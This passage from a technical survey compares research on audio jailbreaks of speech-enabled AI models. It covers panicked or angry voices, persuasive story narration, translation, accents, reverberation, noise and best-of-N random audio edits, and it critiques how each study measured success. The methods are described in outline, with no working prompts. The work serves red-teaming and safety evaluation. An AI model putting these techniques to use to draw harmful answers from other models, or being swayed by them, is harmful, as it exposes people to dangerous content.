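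At the other extreme, 51 requests failed in every delivery. Whether a request is vulnerable therefore seems to depend on its content, and almost any departure from a neutral voice seems to be enough for a vulnerable request to succeed. Topic may play a part, since 10 of 15 requests about self-harm succeeded in at least one delivery, but only 4 of 14 requests for hate speech did.

Qian and Li did not play the neutral recording six times, so the pooled figure of 46.3% has no direct baseline. But six independent attempts at the neutral rate would break at most about 23% of requests, well below the rate for a single attempt in a panicked voice. Repetition therefore cannot explain the result for Qwen2-Audio.

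For GPT-4o, repeated attempts might explain much of the increase. The six deliveries together succeeded on 15 of 95 requests (15.8%), compared with 2.1% for neutral speech, but Qian and Li give no counts for single deliveries. Six independent attempts, each with a 2.1% chance of success, would succeed at least once on about 12% of requests. Real repeated attempts are not fully independent and would succeed on fewer, so delivery probably contributed something, but 15 successes are too few to estimate how much.

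Qian and Li also report pooled rates of 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39.8% for the open model SALMONN, but treat them as descriptive only. Neither percentage matches a whole number of requests out of 95, so the rates presumably come from other sets of recordings.

### What changed along with the tone

PJ-Break holds the words fixed, but each delivery changes several acoustic features at once. The panicked voice, for example, was higher, more variable and faster than the neutral one, so the results can't show which feature mattered. No single feature explains all of them either. Attacks spoken at 235 words per minute and attacks whispered at 120 both succeeded about three times in ten, as did voices with more pitch variation than normal and voices with less.

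The researchers couldn't make the first voice low enough for the commanding delivery, so they used a different, male voice. The change of speaker may explain some of that delivery's 29 successes. Four requests succeeded only in this voice, and leaving them out reduces the pool from 44 to 40, so the main result doesn't depend on the commanding delivery.

Another experiment compared the effects of emotional wording and an emotional voice. Neutral words in a neutral voice succeeded on 4 requests. Urgent, angry or authoritative words in the same voice succeeded on 11. Neutral words in an emotional voice succeeded on 44, and emotional words in an emotional voice succeeded on 48. Qian and Li conclude that the voice matters far more than the wording.

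But this comparison may be unfair. No single delivery succeeded on more than 38 requests, and 44 is the count for all six deliveries together, so the emotional voice apparently had six attempts at each request while the neutral voice had one. If the emotional wording also had only one attempt, the difference between 11 and 44 is weak evidence, since six independent attempts, each with an 11 in 95 chance of success, could break 52% of the requests. It is fairer to compare 11 with 38, the count for panic, the best single delivery. The conclusion probably still holds, but by a smaller margin.

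Almost all the speech was synthetic. To check whether people could produce the same effect, Qian and Li asked three speakers to record the same 20 requests, once in a coached panicked voice and once in a commanding one. The panicked recordings succeeded 25 times in 60, and the commanding ones 19 times in 60. These rates are close to the synthetic ones, but each set of 60 recordings covers only 20 requests, and the 25 successes could come from as few as nine of them. The test shows that panicked human speech can obtain harmful answers, but not how much the panic added, because the paper gives no rate for the same people speaking calmly.

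In a replay test, a smartphone played recordings from a metre away in a quiet room. Some recordings still produced harmful answers, though less often than direct digital input did. The researchers give no counts.

### Emotion and intensity in ten models

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* and found a much smaller effect on Qwen2-Audio. They synthesised all 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at low, medium and high intensity. This gave 8,320 recordings with the speaker's characteristics held fixed. They resynthesised any recording for which fewer than three annotators agreed on the emotion and its intensity.

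GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and contained harmful information. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. The last three columns cover the emotion that produced the most unsafe answers from each model.

| Model | Typed | Neutral voice | Worst emotion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.31 | 1.54 | Sadness | 2.31 | 3.46 | 2.50 |
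| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.96 | 0.19 | Sadness | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.88 | 0.38 | Fear | 1.15 | 1.35 | 0.58 |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.65 | 34.23 | Happiness | 34.62 | 29.04 | 32.88 |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.46 | 72.88 | Disgust | 88.08 | 72.31 | 82.69 |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.19 | 64.04 | Anger | 70.96 | 74.23 | 70.19 |
| SpeechGPT | 19.04 | 17.50 | Sadness | 15.58 | 17.69 | 15.77 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 | 3.27 | Anger | 3.46 | 3.65 | 16.92 |
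| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.12 | 1.73 | Disgust | 2.69 | 3.27 | 3.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.35 | 3.08 | Disgust | 3.27 | 6.15 | 5.00 |

No single emotion was the most dangerous for every model, and stronger emotion did not reliably produce more unsafe answers. Feng and colleagues say that medium intensity often carries the greatest risk. It did for five of the ten models, but it was the safest level for both versions of SALMONN. If intensity had no effect, there would still be about a one in seven chance of medium being the riskiest level for at least five of the nine models whose results varied. Many of the differences are also tiny. Qwen2-Audio's rise from 2.50% to 3.46%, for example, is five requests out of 520.

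MiniCPM-o-2.6 is the clear exception. It gave unsafe answers to 17 requests spoken in a neutral voice and to 88 spoken in a strongly angry one. The study kept the words and speaker fixed and tried each recording once. The result is good evidence that delivery alone can matter a great deal for some models.

### The conflict over Qwen2-Audio

Results for Qwen2-Audio differ widely between the two studies. An angry voice drew harmful answers to 36.8% of requests in PJ-Break but 1.15% in the emotion study, where it drew fewer than a neutral voice. A panicked voice succeeded 40% of the time in PJ-Break, compared with 1.47% for a fearful voice in the emotion study.

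A stricter judge can't explain this. Feng and colleagues also counted every reply that lacked a standard refusal phrase, whatever its content, and found 5.51% for fear and 2.95% for anger. Even if none of the unsafe answers were among those replies, the two groups together would total only 7.0% for fear and 4.1% for anger.

A third study's results agree with those of the emotion study. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) edited recordings of 2,497 openly harmful questions, changing one feature at a time. They counted an answer as harmful if it had at least 50 words and was flagged by Meta's Llama Guard 3, which was also one of PJ-Break's three judges. Playing the speech at 1.5 times its original speed raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers only from 16.8% to 17.9%. In PJ-Break, the rate rose from 4.2% to 33.7% when the delivery was 1.57 times the neutral pace.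 In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, slowing the speech to half speed lowered the rate by 4.4 percentage points, and a screaming delivery lowered it by 3.7.

Pace had larger effects on SALMONN 13B, where slower speech raised the rate by 16.8 points and faster speech lowered it by 22.9. But the rate for GPT-4o's audio model, tested on 262 questions, changed by at most 1.5 points. These results don't show that fast speech generally weakens refusals.

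Something in the set-ups must account for the different results. Feng and colleagues gave the models a typed instruction to respond to the speech, whereas the attacker in PJ-Break controls only audio. A typed instruction might make a model treat the recording more like text. The studies also used different synthesisers, and Cheng and colleagues changed the pace by editing finished recordings instead of synthesising fast speech. The choice of requests probably explains some of the difference in baselines, which run from 1.5% to 16.8% for the same model in a plain voice. That choice less readily explains why delivery multiplied the rate by nine in one study and barely changed it in the others.

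PJ-Break's baseline for SALMONN is also odd. Qian and Li report that SALMONN gave harmful answers to 5.1% to 7.2% of requests in text or a neutral voice, but Feng and colleagues found rates of 34% for the smaller SALMONN and 73% for the larger one in a neutral voice.

Another team could settle the question by rerunning PJ-Break's recordings through Qwen2-Audio, but Qian and Li have withheld their data and code to avoid helping attackers. Until someone repeats the experiment, PJ-Break is best read as a strong result from one set-up that two larger studies of the same model did not reproduce.

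There is less evidence about whispering. Feng and colleagues included it in their 2026 comparison of many versions of each request, but only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. The rest were translations, so the overall figure can't isolate the effect of whispering or changing pace when the words stay the same.

### Looking for the refusal inside the model

Qian and Li also examined Qwen2-Audio's internal states, using 200 separate examples, to see whether emotional speech weakens something linked to refusal. Their method rests on a refusal direction, which is the same kind of difference between averages that Peng and Nuchged used for angry and neutral clips, but taken between harmful and harmless requests. In the notation of Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*,

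$$r = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H-\mu_B\rVert}$$

where $\mu_H$ is the average state for harmful requests and $\mu_B$ the average for harmless ones. For any new recording with state $x$, the product $x^\top r$ gives its position along this direction. A high value usually goes with refusal.

In PJ-Break, neutral recordings averaged +0.42 on this measure, fast ones −0.18, commanding ones −0.24 and panicked ones −0.31. Emotional speech also reduced the cosine similarity between the state at layer 14 and the average state during a refusal from 0.92 to 0.65. These shifts broadly fit the attack results, though fast speech moved the state less than commanding speech and still succeeded slightly more often.

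This correlation doesn't establish a cause. If a panicked voice makes the model less likely to refuse, its internal state will look less like a refusal, whatever the reason. The researchers therefore tried activation patching, in which they replace part of the model's internal state during a run and check whether the answer changes.

They first had to choose which part to replace. Each layer contains several attention heads, which pass information between positions in the input. They scored every head by how well it separated harmful states from refusing ones, multiplied by how far panic shifted it:

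$$I_{\ell,h} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\ell,h}\times\left|\Delta\mathrm{Ref}_{\ell,h}\right|$$

The highest score went to head 11 in layer 14. On examples they had not used for the ranking, they then replaced that head's output with a value from benign input:

$$a \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{emotional}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{benign}}$$

Full replacement ($\lambda=1$) reduced harmful answers, half replacement had an intermediate effect, and random values changed little. These results are consistent with the replaced part of the network contributing to the effect. But Qian and Li don't report how large the reductions were, and they present the analysis as exploratory. They also describe the network as having 28 layers with 28 heads each, whereas Cheng and colleagues plotted a layer numbered 31 in the same model. At least one description must be wrong, so the exact location is doubtful.

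Foo and Lee's September 2026 experiments show how much more is needed to establish a cause. They studied five other audio-native models and measured how strongly each leaned towards refusal from the scores $z_t$ it gave to possible first words of its answer:

$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in C}e^{z_t}$$

$R$ contains typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", and $C$ contains typical openings of compliant answers, such as "Sure". The researchers then removed the refusal direction from the model's state at one layer at a time and measured the change in $G$.

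In Qwen2.5-Omni, the states at layer 8 separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction at that layer lowered $G$ by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 at layer 16. As with tone, a model's states can contain information that doesn't affect its answer, so the shifts in PJ-Break's measurements are weak evidence on their own.

Even a large change in $G$ may leave the answer unchanged. Foo and Lee lowered $G$ by between 5.6 and 7.7 in four models. This turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, 49% of Voxtral's, 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio started with stronger refusals, which may have protected them. A panicked voice could likewise change $G$ by the same amount in two models but cause only one to give a harmful answer.

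In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction found using text alone worked almost as well on spoken requests, producing 99% of the effect. Much of the model's refusal behavior seems to come from its underlying text model. If the same is true of Qwen2-Audio, a change of voice would have to disrupt how the request reaches that inherited mechanism. To test this, researchers could restore the refusal component while the model processes panicked recordings and count how many refusals return. Foo and Lee recovered 95% of the lost margin when they restored a component they had removed themselves.

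Refusal may also depend on more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 11 directions that produce different kinds of refusal, so speech that weakens one may leave others intact.

### Why a change of voice might work

Qian and Li favor the explanation that developers rarely include intense speech in safety training, so a model that learned to refuse calm requests might not refuse the same words in an unfamiliar voice. This would explain why five very different deliveries all worked in PJ-Break, mostly on the same requests. But it fits the other studies poorly, because angry, frightened and accelerated speech should have been unfamiliar to Qwen2-Audio in those too.

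Cheng and colleagues suggest why unfamiliar sound might not matter. In Qwen2-Audio's encoder, recordings clustered by the type of edit. By layer 8 of the language model they clustered by meaning, and by the last layer little trace of the edits remained. In SALMONN 7B, recordings stayed clustered by edit through every layer, and the edits changed its answers far more than they changed Qwen2-Audio's. Unfamiliar speech may therefore weaken refusals only in models that fail to separate the voice from the words. Qwen2-Audio seems to separate them well for these edits, so this doesn't explain PJ-Break's result either.

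A second possibility is that the model has learned to help people in distress, so it treats a panicked voice as an emergency and answers at once. The high success rate for self-harm requests is consistent with this, but a gap that large between self-harm and the other topics would arise by chance about one time in ten. Requests about illegal activities succeeded nearly as often, 10 times in 17. This explanation also doesn't account for the success of fast or commanding speech, so it can't be the main cause, though it could add a little to the effect of panic, which was the most successful delivery.

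The model may also mishear the request. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper-Aware LLM* that whispered speech causes recognition systems to miss words or transcribe noise as words nobody said. If Qwen2-Audio missed the one word that made a request alarming, it might answer instead of refusing. PJ-Break's transcript check makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model could still mishear a recording that another recogniser transcribes correctly.

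Mishearing usually works against the attacker, though. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with recordings of real voices and counted separately the answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. These made up 9.9% of answers from GPT-realtime-2, OpenAI's speech model, and 3.5% from Qwen2-Audio. PJ-Break counts only substantive harmful answers, so most misunderstandings would lower its success rates. Whispering, probably the hardest delivery to recognise, was the least successful of the five non-neutral ones. Asking Qwen2-Audio to transcribe each successful recording would show how often it had heard the whole request.

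### Why VoxSafeBench found little loss of refusal

Wang and colleagues found that varied voices barely changed refusal rates, which seems to contradict PJ-Break. The mix of voices explains part of the difference. Their varied speech included no whispering or deliberate changes of pace, and only 13 of the 116 English reference recordings they list were angry or fearful. If they used all 116 equally often, and anger and fear had the same effect as in PJ-Break, the average refusal rate would fall by about four percentage points. The other emotions might lower it further, but averaging could still hide most of a strong effect in a few voices.

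The models also differ. VoxSafeBench tested newer ones and didn't include Qwen2-Audio. Newer models may have better safety training or separate the voice from the words more reliably.

However, both studies tested GPT-4o's audio model. In VoxSafeBench, it refused 97.0% of harmful English requests in clean speech and 97.3% in varied speech. PJ-Break's 15.8% for GPT-4o is compatible with this because PJ-Break allows six attempts per request. Together, the two benchmarks give little reason to think that an unusual voice makes any single attempt on GPT-4o much more likely to succeed.

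## Speaker traits, accents and repeated audio edits

An attacker can also change who seems to be speaking, giving a request the voice of a child, an old man or someone from another country. Another method is to prepare many versions of one recording and submit them until one works. Studies of these methods report some of the highest success rates in the field, but several also rewrote or translated the requests, so their headline figures combine the effects of the sound and the new wording.

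### Age, gender and emotion

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBreak*, built an attack in three parts. GPT-4 first rewrites a harmful request in one of seven emotional styles, adding interjections and pauses but keeping the meaning. A speech synthesiser then reads the new text in a voice modelled on a reference clip, with a matching emotion, one of five age groups and one of two genders. This gives 70 possible styles. Finally, a small neural network, the policy, chooses a style to suit the request. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to maximise

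$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\;s\sim\pi_\theta(q)}\left[J\big(M(a_{q,s})\big)\right]$$

where $a_{q,s}$ is request $q$ spoken in style $s$, $M$ is the model under attack and $J$ scores how harmful its answer is. The researchers trained the policy on 200 requests from AdvBench and tested the attack on 50 others.

Li and colleagues tested age and gender separately, with the original wording. Across four open models, attacks in elderly voices succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than those in children's voices, and attacks in male voices 8.3 points more often than those in female voices. They suggest that low-pitched voices are more dangerous. PJ-Break doesn't support this, because its most successful delivery, panic, was higher-pitched than the neutral voice. A reference clip also carries over the speaker's pace, timbre and recording quality, so pitch may not be the cause. The models may have misheard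 the children's voices more often. A less likely explanation is that they responded more cautiously to children, since the models in VoxSafeBench rarely adapted their answers to a child's voice.

The researchers built the full attack by adding one part at a time. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with three attempts per request.

| Version of the request | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox | Average |
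|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, plain voice | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Emotional words, plain voice | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| Emotional words, random voice style | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 | 19.2 |
| Emotional words, style chosen by the policy | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 | 26.9 |

The average gain of 22 points comes in nearly equal parts from the new wording, the new voice and the choice of style. The choice of style affects both wording and sound, because the emotion that the policy picks determines how GPT-4 rewrites the request and how the synthesiser reads it. Sound therefore accounts for between about one third and two thirds of the average gain.

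The split varies a lot by model. A new voice added 9.4 points on Ultravox but only 1.9 on Qwen2-Audio. The Qwen2-Audio result is closer to the findings of the two large studies that found the model insensitive to delivery than to those of PJ-Break. Three attempts don't explain the gains by themselves, since Li and colleagues found that repeating plain speech did not raise its success rate.

The size of the gain depends on how success is measured. The success rates above come from a classifier that checks whether the model directly answered the request. The rate of policy violations, measured with Llama Guard, rose from 4.5% to only 16.6% on average. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the classifier counted 22.2% of answers as successes, but only 7.6% were counted as policy violations. Ultravox's answers often began with an eager offer to help but then contained little harmful content.

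Li and colleagues also combined their styles with three existing attacks. Across plain speech and these three attacks, the average gain ranged from 7.1 to 22.3 points. A policy trained only on Qwen2-Audio added between 2.1 and 9.5 points on GPT-4o.

### A story and the voice that tells it

Fictional framing is an old way to jailbreak text models, and it works in speech too. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, started from DeepInception, a text jailbreak that places a request inside a story with several nested layers. They had a synthesiser read the stories in a neutral voice and in five styles that psychologists associate with persuasion, such as authority or warmth. They also tested requests without a story, which makes it possible to separate the wording from the voice. These are the success rates on 300 requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set:

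| Model | Plain request, neutral voice | Story, neutral voice | Story, best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.3% | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1.0% | 47.3% | 66.7% |

On Gemini, the story added almost 84 points and the best voice added 0.3. On GPT-4o, the story added 46 points and the best voice added 19. Picking the best of five styles after the fact slightly overstates the voice's effect, but every style beat the neutral reading by at least nine points on this set. On another set of 100 requests, however, four of the five styles did no better than neutral.

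Without a story, an urgent voice raised GPT-4o's rate from 1.0% to 1.6% and Gemini's from 4.3% to 5.6%, or about two and four more requests out of 300. The simplified model of refusal from earlier in this report explains how a voice could matter so much with a story and so little without one. GPT-4o's rise from 47.3% to 66.7% with a story is a shift of 0.8 in the log-odds, which would raise a success rate of 1.0% to only 2.2%. A persuasive voice may therefore shift the log-odds by a similar amount each time, but have a visible effect only when the wording has already brought the model close to answering.

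The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues report that stories in a neutral voice succeeded 56.2% of the time in one comparison and 80.3% in another, apparently under the same conditions. The best style reached 84.6%, so the voice added either 28 or 4 percentage points, depending on which neutral result is used. Only 13.1% of the failed attempts on this model were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped early, repeated itself endlessly or did both, so a failed attack doesn't mean that its safety training worked.

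The paper's best-known result, a 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from a different experiment, which adapted an earlier attack called AdvWave. A language model rewrote each request over as many as 30 rounds, guided by the target's answers. With a standard voice in every round, the attack succeeded on 89.61% of AdvBench's 520 requests. Keeping the best-scoring vocal style in each round raised the rate to 98.26%.

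The styles thus added 8.65 points, or 45 requests, which is a large gain given that the standard voice had failed on only 54. Yu and colleagues say that both versions had the same attack budget, but finding the best style in each round seems to require trying several, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. Most of the 98.26% still comes from repeated rewriting, and a filter that reads the transcript would have had 30 rounds of suspicious text to check.

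A small test with human speakers found a difference in the same direction as the synthetic results. On both GPT-4o and Gemini, reading 20 story prompts in an authoritative voice succeeded on two more prompts than reading them plainly, but a difference of two prompts is too small to estimate an effect.

Some benchmarks are designed to test mainly the effect of wording. According to the survey by Feng and colleagues, JALMBench applies existing text jailbreaks to harmful requests and converts the results to speech. A high success rate on it shows that a text attack still works when spoken, but provides little evidence about the effects of tone or accent.

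### Accents, translations and reverberation

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, translated AdvBench's requests into five languages and tested them in typed and spoken form on five open models. Translation changes every word of the transcript, so comparing spoken German with spoken English mixes the effects of language and sound. A fairer comparison is between spoken German and the same German typed. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, averaged over the models.

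| Language | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| French | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Spanish | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Italian | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Portuguese | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| German | 3.9 | 12.3 |

In English, spoken requests succeeded no more often than typed ones. Translating typed requests into German raised the success rate by only 1.5 points, but speaking the German version added another 8.4. The combination matters more than either change alone, perhaps because these models had less safety training in German and also understand spoken German less well. They answered 90% of simple spoken questions correctly in English and 63% in German. But poor comprehension can't be the whole explanation, because they answered only 58% correctly in French, and French requests succeeded much less often than German ones.

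Roh and colleagues tested accents by keeping the English words fixed and changing the voice. Attacks using voices trained on English from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria succeeded 2.5% of the time on average, about the same as with American English. Attacks using synthetic voices built for other languages but made to read English succeeded 11.4% of the time, ranging from 2.8% for a Chinese voice to 19.3% for a Japanese one. However, a Japanese synthesiser reading English may mispronounce words in ways that no Japanese speaker would. The first group is therefore better evidence about real accents, and its low rates suggest that an accent alone has little effect on these models.

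The highest figures come from reverberation, the overlapping reflections that blur speech in a large or hard-walled space. To check how well the words survived each edit, the researchers ran the recordings through Whisper and computed the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words that the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words in the script. For English, the error rates and the attack results rise together:

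| Edit | Word error rate | Unsafe answers, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0% |
| Simulated whisper | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| Echo | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Guitar-like reverberation | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Room reverberation | 37.7% | 27.7% |
| Railway reverberation | 47.6% | 28.4% |

Edits that left the words mostly clear barely changed the rate, while those that damaged the words raised it at least eightfold. The simulated whisper was ordinary speech made quieter and duller, with noise added, so its small effect doesn't contradict PJ-Break's result for a whispering voice.

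A model might answer a distorted request because it fails to recognize the alarming word but recognizes enough of the rest. The German results fit this explanation, since the mildest of the three reverberations produced the highest rate of unsafe answers, 41.6%, while the two that garbled the speech most produced 32% to 33%. But echo also raised the German rate, from 12.3% to 28.5%, with a word error rate of only 14.2%. Changed words therefore probably explain much of the effect in English and less of it in German.

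These answers were also probably not all useful to an attacker. Roh and colleagues report the largest increase for a Kenyan-accented voice with room reverberation, which raised MERaLiON's rate from 4% to 61.25%. Whisper's word error rate on that kind of recording was 101%, so it made more errors than there were words in the script. A model that recognized so few of the words could hardly have answered the intended request reliably. The researchers checked Llama Guard's verdicts by hand and found few mistakes, but they checked recordings with echo, which are much easier to understand.

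### Thousands of versions of one recording

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) showed that an attacker could get harmful answers by randomly changing a request and trying again. People recorded 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. A program then randomly changed each recording's speed, pitch and volume, mixed in other speech, noise and music, and submitted the result. It repeated this with new random changes until the model gave a harmful answer or had refused 7,200 times.

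The attack succeeded on 59% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% with GPT-4o's Realtime API and 87% with DiVA, an open model. The script stayed the same, so new wording played no part, although some edits may have made the words harder to hear. The researchers also reviewed the flagged answers by hand because, over so many attempts, even an automatic judge that rarely made mistakes would eventually count a failure as a success. Newer models have replaced all four, so the way success grew with the number of attempts is of more lasting interest than the percentages.

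Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate $A$ after $N$ attempts roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log A(N) = aN^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ reflects how resistant the model is at the start, and $b$ how quickly the success rate rises with further attempts. If $b$ were 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve the left-hand side. A success rate of 25% would then rise to 50%, and another tenfold increase would raise it to 71%. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted audio success rates at 7,200 attempts with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

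This gradual curve arises because some requests are much easier to break than others. If random edits of request $i$ succeed with average probability $p_i$, and attempts are independent, the expected success rate over $n$ requests is

$$A(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Easy requests succeed within a few attempts, while hard ones take thousands. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) uses a more general version of this formula and argues that the growth isn't a true power law. In Biroli's model, the share of requests that still fail drops faster and faster on a logarithmic scale, so a power law fitted to early attempts would underestimate later success. Hughes and colleagues saw such underestimates for the models with the highest final success rates, though they attributed them partly to their resampling method. Biroli tested only text models with up to 9 billion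 parameters, so the argument may not apply to audio.

The edits raised the success rate beyond what repetition alone achieved. When Hughes and colleagues submitted the unedited recordings 500 times, the success rate was about a third of that for 500 edited versions on GPT-4o, and about a fifth on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Yet the successful recordings were unreliable. When the researchers replayed an audio clip that had worked, it worked again only 15% of the time on average. They conclude that the method exploits randomness in the model and doesn't find dependable weaknesses. The 15% also shows that the search found something, however. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular edited version of a request succeeds. A random search is more likely to stop at a version with a high $p$, so the expected success rate on replay is

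$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

If every version of a hard request had the same one-in-a-thousand chance, a replay would succeed 0.1% of the time. A rate of 15% means some versions were far more effective than others. But Hughes and colleagues found no clear relationship between the edits that worked and the request's topic, so an attacker couldn't predict which version to use.

These models were likely to refuse, but meaningless changes to the sound shifted the probability of refusal. A single refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the next version of the same request.

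Edits chosen in advance and applied one at a time usually have less effect. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng and colleagues separately varied features such as emphasis, speed, pitch and background noise. Changing the speed affected SALMONN but had little effect on GPT-4o or Qwen2-Audio. According to the survey by Feng and colleagues, certain accents also weakened SALMONN noticeably. An edit that looks harmless on average can still help an attacker who tries thousands of combinations.

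### Ten models under the same attacks

Most of these studies used different models, requests and judges, so their percentages are hard to compare. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested several kinds of attack on ten open models, using the same 100 harmful requests. In narrative framing, a language model rewrote each request as a role-play, and a synthesiser read it once in a neutral voice. For acoustic variation, which produced the 45.8% figure given earlier, they made 20 spoken versions of each request in different languages and voices. For signal edits, they made 20 versions of the plain recording with changes such as pitch shifts, noise, echo and compression. An attack with 20 versions counted as a success if any version worked.

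The table gives success rates in percent without any added defence. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | Plain speech | Narrative, one version | Acoustic, any of 20 | Signal, any of 20 | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 5 | 55 | 62 | 6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 12 | 32 | 3 | 18 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat 8B | 0 | 37 | 44 | 3 | 14 |
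| MiDashengLM 7B | 13 | 52 | 60 | 37 | 5 |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 56 |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7 | 35 | 59 | 34 | 12 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2 | 20 | 53 | 13 | 24 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 0 | 45 | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 6 | 75 | 53 | 24 | 10 |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 19 | 86 | 66 | 40 | 1 |
| Average | 7.1 | 37.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 | 17.1 |

Acoustic variation has the highest average, at 45.8%, but the name is misleading because the researchers translated most of the requests. Of the 283 English recordings, 100 were the plain versions that opened each set of 20, so about nine in ten of the 1,900 altered recordings were in another language. The average therefore reflects changes in both language and voice, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

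Signal edits are better evidence about the effect of sound because they keep the English script. Whisper mistranscribed only 1.9% of the words in a sample that the researchers checked, a far lower rate than in the reverberant recordings of Roh and colleagues. The edits raised the average success rate from 7.1% to 22.3%, but nearly all of the increase came from six models. Signal edits had little effect on DeSTA2.5-Audio, Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni, with success rates of 1% to 3%, while acoustic variation succeeded on 24% to 44% of requests. Translation is the most likely reason for that gap, though the voices changed too.

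MOSS-Audio 4B's low figures are less impressive than they look because it refused more than half of all harmless requests. Unusually, Audio Flamingo 3 answered 22% of plainly spoken harmful requests but only 5% of those framed as stories, while signal edits succeeded on 62%.

Randomness in the model's answers can't explain the gains from trying 20 versions. Feng and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, so playing the same recording 20 times should produce nearly the same answer each time. Changes to the input therefore caused the jump from 7.1% to 45.8% discussed at the start of this report, though most of those changes altered the words as well as the voice.

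### From any of 20 to a single utterance

A best-of-20 figure is still not the chance that one recording will succeed. Let $k_i$ be the number of versions of request $i$ that worked, from 0 to 20. The two rates are then

$$\text{any of 20} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[k_i\geq 1],\qquad \text{one at random} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{k_i}{20}$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If just one version worked for each vulnerable request, the first rate could be 45.8% while a recording picked at random succeeded only 2.3% of the time. If all 20 versions worked, both rates would be 45.8%. The published average is compatible with anything in between. For signal edits, the corresponding range is 1.1% to 22.3%.

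Even the lower limits matter to a developer, because a jailbreaker can usually try 20 times and needs only one success. Someone who plants a hidden instruction in a video or phone call may get only one chance, so the relevant rate is the one for a single recording. That rate also applies to an ordinary user with an unusual voice, who isn't looking for a weakness.

Narrative framing had a lower average success rate than acoustic variation (37.6% against 45.8%), but it used one recording per request instead of 20. It also took about 12 seconds per request, including audio preparation and judging, compared with 75 seconds for acoustic variation. Narrative framing was more effective per attempt if fewer than 37.6% of the individual acoustic recordings worked, but the published averages don't show whether this was the case.

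## Nonspeech sounds and vocal traits as triggers

All the attacks described so far put the request into words, even the one in VoxSafeBench that used a quieter background voice. A sound without words can rarely direct a model's behavior unless someone has tampered with the model's training.

### Noise and silence in ordinary models

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave 350 harmful questions as text to four unmodified open models (Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and both sizes of SALMONN). With each question, they attached 2 to 14 seconds of silence or one of two kinds of random noise. They tried each question five times and counted the attack as successful if Llama Guard 3 flagged any of the answers.

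With no audio attached, Qwen-Audio gave a harmful answer to 19.7% of the questions. Across 21 combinations of sound and length, the meaningless recordings changed that rate by up to 32.58%. This figure appears to be in percentage points, in which case it must be an increase, because the rate could not fall by more than 19.7 points. Random noise affected all four models, while silence had little effect on SALMONN.

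Noise can make a model less likely to refuse a request, but the request itself was in the typed question. Yang and colleagues suggest that the audio moves the model's internal state to a region where its safety training is less reliable. Their plots show the states moving, but each point is an average over the whole input, apparently including the audio, so adding audio would move it even if the model handled the question exactly as before.

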